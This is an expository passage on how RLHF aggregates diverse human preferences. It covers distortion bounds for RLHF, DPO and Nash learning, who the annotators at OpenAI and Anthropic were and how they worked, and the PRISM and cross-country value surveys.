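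Although a reward model can't see hidden context, it can notice that choices about some answers conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a method around this, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores. In the simpler version it produces a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and predicts that

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right)$$

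where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting this formula gives a large $s$ to answers on which people's choices conflict. A second version spreads each answer's probability over ten fixed score levels.

They tested both on Anthropic's public data, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include which criterion the annotator used. At first this caused little trouble, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the model could infer the criterion from the prompt. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite goal. They then collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers.

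| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the bottom 1% of an answer's range. A jailbroken answer tends to be both helpful and harmful, so its range is wide and its cautious score is low. The method also detected the mixture of goals. In the ten-level version, the answers explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two together.

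This was a favourable test, because the researchers had planted the conflict themselves and scored reward models without training a chatbot. Caution also helped because harm mattered more than lost helpfulness in these cases, which people had to judge for themselves. In the stress example, distributional preference learning could show that raters disagree, but not that distress is the reason or that sympathy is worth ten times as much to those who need it.

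### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average benefit a training method can lose. For a given population, they divided the highest average benefit any permitted model could achieve by the average benefit of the model the method produces. The method's distortion is this ratio in the population where it is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get, on average, half the benefit that was possible.

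Their users are less rigid than those in the hidden-context model. Each user's benefit $u(x)$ from an answer $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them and is unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$ in RLHF's training objective. With $\beta = 5$, someone who gains 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while someone with only 0.1 at stake picks it 62% of the time. How often people make mistakes therefore gives some information about how much they care.

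That information helps in the stress example, but not enough. Dividing the benefits by ten to fit the scale gives calm raters a gain of 0.1 from advice and distressed raters a gain of 1 from sympathy. With $\beta = 5$, advice now wins 49.9% of comparisons instead of 80%. The fitted rewards are almost equal, although sympathy does 2.5 times as much good overall.

Gölz and colleagues turned a case like this into a lower bound. A small minority gains 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while everybody else gains a little from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every comparison is a coin toss. A training method can then only guess which answer is special, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

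$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 1$ it is only 1.08. Oddly, the bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because fewer mistakes mean less evidence about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick their worst option over their best about 1% of the time, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34. With several comparisons from each user, an elaborate method could look for people who consistently favour the same unusual answer, but the standard methods don't, and the bound still applies to them.

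RLHF does worse than the bound. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues found cases in which distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no upper limit for some choices of which pairs to compare. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

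The exponential case involves three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose that 97% of users gain 1 from $c$, 0.2 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, while the other 3% gain 1 from $b$ and nothing from the others. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$. With $\beta = 5$, $b$ beats $c$ 3.6% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 3.2% of the time, so $b$ gets a slightly higher reward than $a$. Suppose also that the starting model almost never writes $c$ and the penalty keeps $c$ rare. That leaves only $a$ and $b$, and training favors $b$, even though its average benefit to users is less than a sixth of $a$'s. Had raters compared $a$ and $b$ directly, $a$ would have won 71% of the time.

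In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model writes. Without a mismatch, and with a cap on extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, which is within a constant factor of the best any method can guarantee. Having raters compare answers from the model about to be trained is therefore less risky than reusing comparisons of another model's answers.

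### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a two-player game and does not use scores. Each player chooses a strategy for answering, which may be a random mixture of answers. A player wins a round if raters prefer their answer to the opponent's. The aim is to find a strategy that no permitted opponent beats more than half the time.

Such a strategy exists even when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no set of scores can represent such a cycle. In the earlier example with steps, sympathy and both, a Nash-trained model with no penalty always gives A, whether or not C is on the list.

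Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, with or without the penalty. The proof relies on drawing straight lines above and below the S-shaped curve $\sigma$. If $U$ is average benefit and $p(x \succ y)$ is the rate at which $x$ beats $y$ across the population, then

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

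Let $x$ be the Nash-trained model and $y$ the model with the highest average benefit. Since $y$ is one of the permitted opponents, $x$ wins against it at least half the time, and the left side of the inequality is not negative. Therefore $U(y)/U(x)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which matches the lower bound. The proof for RLHF can't use this direct comparison between the two models. It has to compare both with the other answers in the data, so it applies the inequality twice, which produces the square.

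None of this helps with the first version of the stress example, where raters choose with certainty and advice wins 80% of the time. Nash learning gives advice to everyone in that case, just as RLHF does. The distortion that the guarantee allows grows without limit as $\beta$ does.

### Guarantees for groups

A model can also do well on average but badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends Nash learning to models that know something about the user and can answer different people differently. The developer lists groups in advance, and a user may belong to several. With enough data, the method satisfies the same distortion bound for every group at once, measured against the best single way of answering that group. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the penalty permits, distortion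 within the group approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues keep one mixture of answers per group rather than training separately for each combination of groups, because every added group can double the number of combinations. A user receives a weighted blend of the mixtures for their groups, and each comparison updates all of those mixtures together. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. This partly answers the objection that situations have too many features to record. Somebody still has to choose the list of groups, and a combination that isn't on the list has no guarantee of its own.

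They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that did worst, average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning left some groups worse off than random choice did. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen personas supplied the ratings, so it is weaker evidence about people.

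The coffee figures are also rare evidence of how far real preferences are from the worst case. The simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, apart from ties. The theory guarantees nothing under this condition, yet even ordinary Nash learning lost only about a fifth of the achievable benefit in the worst-off group. None of the theorems gives the probability of meeting a bad population. Estimating that probability requires ratings of how much people care, which ordinary comparison data lack. Four coffees are also a small sample of what people ask language models about, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

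The method would work for the person under stress if distress were one of the groups. A model that could recognise distress would achieve the average benefit of 2.8 from the first example, which is more than any single way of answering achieves. But the developer would have to know each person's state both when they rate answers and when they ask for help, and an account can store someone's age or occupation far more easily than their current emotional state.

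### From one prompt to many

All the guarantees above consider each prompt separately and assume that raters have compared its possible answers many times. In practice, annotators see only a few answers to each prompt, and users send prompts that no annotator has seen. A reward model fills these gaps by giving similar scores to similar text. Gölz and colleagues deliberately leave this generalization out of their analysis.

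*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examined reward models that score each answer with a weighted sum of features that the answers share. Such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Borda count never does this, so the problem comes from tying the answers' scores together through shared features. A different loss function is unlikely to help, because the result covers a broad class of convex losses, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

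Real reward models are neural networks, which are more flexible than a weighted sum but still don't score every answer independently. Sharing information between prompts can also reduce the problem of hidden context, as it did when the reward model inferred from Anthropic's original prompts whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harm. A reward model might similarly learn that people who write "I can't cope" tend to prefer sympathy. It would then score replies to similar messages more accurately, unless the sender was joking.

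## Documents, audits and interviews on who the annotators are

The theorems on merging preferences apply to any population of raters, so what they imply for a real model depends partly on who rated its answers. The best-known figures on raters come from two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Later authors sometimes misquote these figures, so the original appendices are worth checking.

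### Two workforces in 2022

OpenAI found InstructGPT's annotators through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, which supplies annotators. It sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues give the nationalities as 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages fit 18 answers, with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. One more Bangladeshi answer would have raised that group's share to 26%.

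Anthropic's annotators were US workers recruited through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site where people do small online tasks for a fee, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). When Anthropic first reviewed its MTurk workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It later sent priority tasks to a "select" group of around 30. A larger general pool mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful answers.

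| | OpenAI | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| White | 31.6% | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15.8% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Under 35 | 73.7% | 25.2% | 46.4% |
| College degree or higher | 89.5% | 64.3% | 71.4% |

The two companies' annotators had little in common except that most had degrees. The surveys also count each worker once, however many comparisons they made, so if a handful of workers produced most of the data, its demographic make-up could be quite different from the table. Non-response adds to the uncertainty. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, reports that about 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks, and that 115 of 324 red-team workers answered a demographic survey. Those 115 are apparently the same people as the general workers in the table.

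Anthropic's paper also reports a much-quoted agreement rate of 63%, which is how often its researchers agreed with its workers on about 320 examples. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 63% is low. However, the largest reward model, which Anthropic had trained on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, probably because it averaged out individual lapses. If so, some of the disagreement came from carelessness rather than a difference in values.

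Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 50% of all OpenAI's crowd workers. The appendix supports 44%, and only among those who answered. They also present the 63% agreement between Anthropic and its workers as agreement among its annotators. The same figure is probably the lower end of the 63% to 77% range that Arzberger and colleagues cite for agreement between annotators. If so, that range mixes agreement among annotators with agreement between a company and its workers.

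Demographic tables don't show whether a model would have behaved differently with other annotators. OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6% accuracy. Replacing some annotators with others therefore made little difference, but all of them had come through the same hiring process. Finding out what a very different group would have changed requires training models on that group's feedback.

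### Disclosure since 2022

Some research papers give more detail. *LaMDA* (2022), on an early conversational model from Google, reports raters' gender and education and acknowledges that the raters may not fully reflect the model's users. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study, also reports disability and religion, and says participants earned at least a living wage. All of them lived in the United States, which the paper attributes to logistics. Research datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment recruit people in several countries, but this doesn't show whom companies hire to train their products.

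Recent company documents use much vaguer wording. Anthropic refers to "crowd workers" and OpenAI to "human trainers", and readers can't tell from either term how many people did the work, where they lived or what they earned. "Human trainers" could mean freelancers with no special knowledge or doctors whom OpenAI pays for their expertise, so it is unclear from the term how far the company has moved towards paid experts. Such a move would matter most for what Coyne treats as questions of fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct.

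*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers' openness out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The new edition added questions and companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. One of the 100 questions in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour, but a total score doesn't show how a company did on that question. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney, at the bottom of the 2025 ranking, shared no information about the data used to build their models, which presumably includes who annotated it.

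### Screening and written guidelines

Companies also select annotators by testing them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers marked prompts and answers for sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and candidates then marked the same material. Candidates also ranked answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its researchers' own. The soft cutoff of 75% agreement that Coyne notes applied to both tasks. Researchers also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7.

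Like a honeypot question, such a test can penalize careful people. For example, a candidate could be marked down for considering the sentence about immigrants an ordinary political complaint when the researchers had flagged it as sensitive. OpenAI tried to cover a range of perspectives, but for legal reasons it could not choose contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

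One result suggests that the screening did little to make annotators rank answers alike. A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

Written guidelines may have more influence. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to settle borderline cases by asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. It also told them that a much more helpful answer could be rated above a slightly more truthful or harmless one, except in high-stakes domains, which included therapy. An annotator comparing replies to the request for help with stress would have to decide whether it counted as therapy, in which case caution came first, or whether a more useful answer could win despite a small risk. The customer-assistant test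 also favours the manner people expect from a company, while someone in distress may want a reply more like a friend's.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let workers define helpfulness for themselves, but the more detailed instructions in their appendix called for the kind of help a friend or an expert would give. When someone described a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", while a practical question should get a concise reply. Conscientious annotators at the two companies could therefore choose different answers to the same message and still agree well with their own colleagues.

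Anthropic's workers also wrote the requests, so unlike OpenAI's annotators, they knew what the person asking wanted. This makes their ratings somewhat closer to situated judgements. But a worker who isn't stressed may still ask for advice about stress because they need a topic for the next paid conversation.

Instructions to annotators can also affect the finished model. OpenAI told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for such hedging, though they did not test this by training a model without it.

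Checking annotators against one another has its own bias. Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations and found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. People who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choice between answers was harder. A company that dismissed annotators for low agreement would therefore tend to keep those who stayed with easy subjects. Anthropic instead spot-checked workers' writing, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would have better judgement. This presumably favoured fluent writers of English. Anthropic also tried MTurk's international workers and judged their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

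### An audit of the values in Anthropic's data

The comparisons may contain evidence of what annotators valued. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the data Anthropic released. They searched nine databases of journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value", and sorted the themes of the papers they found into seven broad values. Five researchers then assigned one of these values to each of 6,501 preferences, which were texts of conversations between a person and the assistant. Before dividing up the work, all five coded the same 200 texts, with an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

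Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, and wisdom and knowledge for another 31%. The researchers distinguished the two by whether someone wanted a fact for immediate use or for deeper understanding. Duty and accountability made up 9.5%, civility and tolerance 7.6%, empathy and helpfulness 6.1%, and well-being and peace 5.9%. Justice and human or animal rights had the smallest share, at 3.1%.

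These figures seem to describe what people talked about more than what annotators preferred. For example, a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and an anxious person's wish to feel more comfortable around people falls under empathy and helpfulness. A collection with many factual questions would contain a lot of information seeking whichever answers the annotators chose.

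A comparison of the preferred and rejected answers supports this reading. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand-coded examples and applied it to the whole dataset. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the texts with the preferred answer and 33.71% of those with the rejected one. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. If annotators had systematically favoured one of these values over another, the shares should have differed between the two sets.

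However, the classifier may have been unable to detect such a difference. It read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each text. The preferred and rejected versions differ only in the last reply, so in a long conversation a classifier reading from the beginning would stop before reaching it. The classifier also performed worst on empathy and well-being, the categories closest to the request about stress. The audit is therefore good evidence that factual requests dominate the data, but only weak evidence about the annotators' values.

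Obi and colleagues also found offensive replies among the preferred answers. One reply to a question about making society less beneficial to women suggested a ridiculous new word for them. The annotator may not have liked this reply. In Anthropic's red-teaming task, workers picked the more harmful of two answers, so the preferred answer was the one they didn't pick, and it could be bad too.

### Time limits and missing training

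Pay and deadlines can influence a rating regardless of the annotator's values. The Alphabet Workers Union, whose members work for Google's parent company and its contractors, studied American data workers with the advocacy group TechEquity through a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

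Accounts from other countries and platforms are similar. WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* mentions people with no medical experience who were employed to review videos of surgery. Tech Policy Press' *Data workers in their own voices* covers a project in which workers research their own workplaces. In it, the journalist Rebecca Rand relays the researcher Milagros Miceli's description of employers who fire people for misunderstanding instructions or working too slowly. A worker in that position has more reason to guess what the client wants than to ask about an unclear instruction.

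The responses to OpenAI's own survey were very different. All 19 respondents agreed that InstructGPT's instructions were clear, and 17 said they were paid fairly. OpenAI also generally told annotators to skip material that required expertise they lacked. Neither survey is a random sample of annotators. People with grievances may be more willing to answer a union's survey, while contractors may be reluctant to criticise a client, even anonymously. The union's survey also covers data work in general, including rating search results, so its percentages can't be applied directly to RLHF.

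Bai and colleagues' account connects working conditions more closely to preference data. MTurk workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's datasets, and MTurk paid them by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations. Workers were told to be suspicious of web links, because the model often invented them, but they still often preferred answers with dead links. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, so haste could plausibly have contributed, although nobody compared these workers with others on an hourly rate.

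### Religion and the rating scale

Recruiting annotators who know a subject doesn't help if the form has no place to record what they know. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes six annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, who rated the toxicity of more than 4,000 online posts about religious conflict on a scale from one to ten. One post said that the hijab and peace could hardly go together and that readers should pick one and ban the other.

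On the form, annotators had to say whether the post explicitly threatened anyone or attacked a named group. It did neither, so under the rules it should score two or three. According to Ahmed, one young woman recognised the kind of sentence that had come before real violence, but she had to give it a single low score. Many of the annotators were students from low-income families who needed the money, and they knew they could lose the work if they hesitated.

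In Coyne's account of annotators' roles, this woman was supplying evidence about harm, and the form discarded the evidence she was especially qualified to give. A free-text box might have preserved it. Merging the ratings can then lose more evidence, because if two of three annotators call a post safe, a majority vote drops the third person's warning. Ahmed reports that a reading of more than 300 major papers from the last five years found a widespread assumption that the majority is right.

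The essay is about labelling toxicity rather than comparing a chatbot's answers, and it relies on one striking case. It argues that religion is at a particular disadvantage because the software treats a secular outlook as neutral. That may be true, but a scale from one to ten would also lose much of the detail in an annotator's knowledge of caste or local politics. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same annotators to rate religious and non-religious threats of similar severity and compare how much each score understates the danger.

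### A proposal to audit raters' state

An annotator's mood and tiredness are also part of the hidden context. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for their effects. They define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in someone's condition during annotation, for example after weeks of reading distressing material. They hypothesize that raters under such strain come to prefer answers that offer sympathy and validation before practical advice. A model trained on their preferences would then offer sympathy because its annotators were stressed, regardless of the user's state.

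If $p_0$ is the probability that unstrained raters prefer the sympathetic answer, strain raises it by $\delta$, and a fraction $f$ of the comparisons come from strained raters, the reward model learns from the average

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose unstrained raters choose sympathy 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 65% of the time, and a fifth of the comparisons come from strained raters. Raters then choose sympathy 53% of the time overall, and its fitted reward is about 0.12 higher than the other answer's. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the exact solution to the training objective gives sympathy 77% of the time. A three-point shift in the data thus becomes a 27-point shift in the model. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured $f$ or $\delta$ for RLHF annotators.

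Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift and might not make it much easier to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Agreement checks could also fail to reveal the problem, because people under the same strain may agree with one another.

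The evidence behind the proposal comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking. They suggest that rankers might also experience strain, either because they move between ranking and these other tasks or because the prompts they rank concern abuse or self-harm.

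They make five predictions, and outsiders can test some of them on public models. One is that the sympathetic pattern should be strongest in replies to people in distress and nearly absent from replies to neutral questions. But deliberately training a model to be gentle with distressed users would produce the same pattern. A more direct prediction is that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing content. Testing it requires records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which companies hold. A company could also test it experimentally by showing annotators the same pair of answers early and late in a shift and randomly assigning the kind of material they see in between.

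## Surveys of how preferences differ between and within countries

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own annotators, so those annotators' ratings can't show what a very different group would have preferred. Two large studies asked much broader samples to judge chatbot answers and recorded each participant's background. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with language models about subjects the participants chose. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026; first version 2025), most of whom work at Meta, had 15,000 people in five countries judge answers to a fixed set of everyday requests.

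### Ratings linked to personal profiles

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The American and British samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to stop any one region from dominating.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a model to behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from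 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest.

A code links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can compare groups of people. They can also compare what someone said they wanted in general with how they rated actual answers.

In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should be aligned with their values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Many people apparently don't much care whether a chatbot shares their values, although they might still object to one that argued against them.

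All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. The answers were also short, because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to 50 words.

### Topics, rankings and the choice of raters

Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. In the first, they sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics and estimated how well gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion predicted which topics people raised. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

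Still, people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. In one cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. People disagreed about which answers were better even when the question was the same, so differences in ratings don't come only from differences in topic.

The second case study ranked the models. Imagine someone who stands at one model, picks another at random, and moves to it with a probability that depends on how often people rated it above the first. If this goes on for long enough, the share of time spent at model $j$ settles at a value $\pi_j$ that satisfies

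$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from model $i$ to model $j$. This share is the model's score. Beating a strong model raises the score more than beating a weak one, whereas Borda count gives every rival equal weight.

The ranking changed with the people in the sample. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But some of these shifts could be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the preference scores were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models.

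These models date from 2023, so their ranks are weak evidence about current ones. The third case study is more useful today because it is about who gets to choose the model. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each picked the model with the highest average rating, then measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 100 generally chose better than panels of 10. In the United States, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the general population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size.

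Panels of 100 white Americans made choices that appeared to suit the whole population better on average than those of representative panels, but that left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panels. Their average was probably higher because white people made up most of the sample.

No single model was most people's favourite. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's favourite at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

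### A survey of 15,000 people

PRISM's participants mostly discussed different things, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues instead showed everyone answers to requests from the same pool of 60. These were ordinary requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region.

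The study uses two dimensions of values that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and accept social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy and tolerance first.

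Each person saw 20 of the requests in their own language, with four short answers to each. For 70% of the requests, two of the answers represented opposite ends of one of these dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers produced the first three by instructing Llama to vary the values in its answers, then selecting and labelling the clearest ones.

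A secular-rational answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Each person's score was the average over their choices, and the researchers scored self-expression against survival in the same way. In all five countries, people's scores were widely scattered around the middle.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced one that people had seen. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, but some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, for example, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but in Hindi it stressed that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

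### How the 41% was calculated

The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension, $m_s$ for secular-rational values and $m_e$ for self-expression. They then counted the people who scored at least that high on both:

$$\text{share matched} = \frac{\text{number of people with } s_i \ge m_s \text{ and } e_i \ge m_e}{\text{number of people}}$$

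Here $s_i$ and $e_i$ are person $i$'s two scores. The figure measures how many people leaned at least as far in the models' direction as the lowest-scoring models did. It doesn't mean 59% of people disliked the models' answers.

Participants chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the scores because the default answer usually leaned towards self-expression, which would have given that side two of the four options. The reason is sensible, but the exclusion also removes the cases where people preferred an ordinary model answer to the hand-picked alternatives. When those choices were included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many remained on the survival side.

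Leaving out the default choices also makes people's scores noisier. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person saw about seven for each, and a typical American would have about three left after the default choices were removed. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the other answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 over three choices. A population with no real differences would therefore also look scattered, and many of its members would fall outside the matched region. Each model's score averages over all the requests, so chance affects it much less.

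The judge's labels are another source of uncertainty. They matched the researchers' labels on 80–91% of the hand-picked answers, which the researchers had chosen for being clearly distinct. Models' free answers are probably harder to classify, since they are often longer and mix several values. The 41% also shouldn't be taken to describe current assistants, because the models are now old. The newest named in the study include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

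### A grieving user and four secular answers

The similarity of models' answers makes it harder to collect people's preferences. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Zhang and colleagues imagine that some users want an answer that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If a developer samples four answers from a model and all four are secular, a religious annotator can only choose between them on other qualities, such as warmth or clarity.

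The training data would then show a religious person choosing a secular answer. Recruiting more religious annotators would not help, because none of them would see the answer they wanted. The same thing can happen in a survey when the options are too narrow.

Suppose a model gives a faith-based answer with probability $q$ each time. Four independent samples include at least one such answer with probability

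$$1-(1-q)^4$$

With $q = 0.04$, that is about 15%. Zhang and colleagues also found that, on average across their everyday requests, only 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, while 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the values in its answers more varied.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four answers together, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". Each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones, so the model is less likely to repeat itself. They call this negatively correlated sampling. The method raised coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. If the four answers were sampled independently, each would need about a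 20% chance of being traditional to reach 60% coverage.

For example, when GPT-4o produced four answers to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" in the usual way, all of them began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote the answers together, one suggested that the user might need a break, another recommended spending just five minutes on the task, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

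To test whether the extra variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's opening messages and prepared three sets of candidate answers. The GPT-4o judge acted as an annotator who always favours one value. The researchers trained a model on the judge's choices, then measured how often the judge rated the new model's answers closer to that value than the original model's. A result of 50% means no change. These are the results for DPO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

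| Value favoured | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's original answers, 21 models | Contrasting answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Contrasting answers written by one model were more useful for training than answers written independently by 21 models. The gain was less reliable when the researchers showed the model ten examples of preferred answers instead of training it. With this method, the small Llama model did worse on survival values with contrasting examples (43%) than with PRISM's original ones (49%). Since the same judge chose the training answers and marked the results, the experiment shows that the data can convey a preference, but not that people would like the resulting model.

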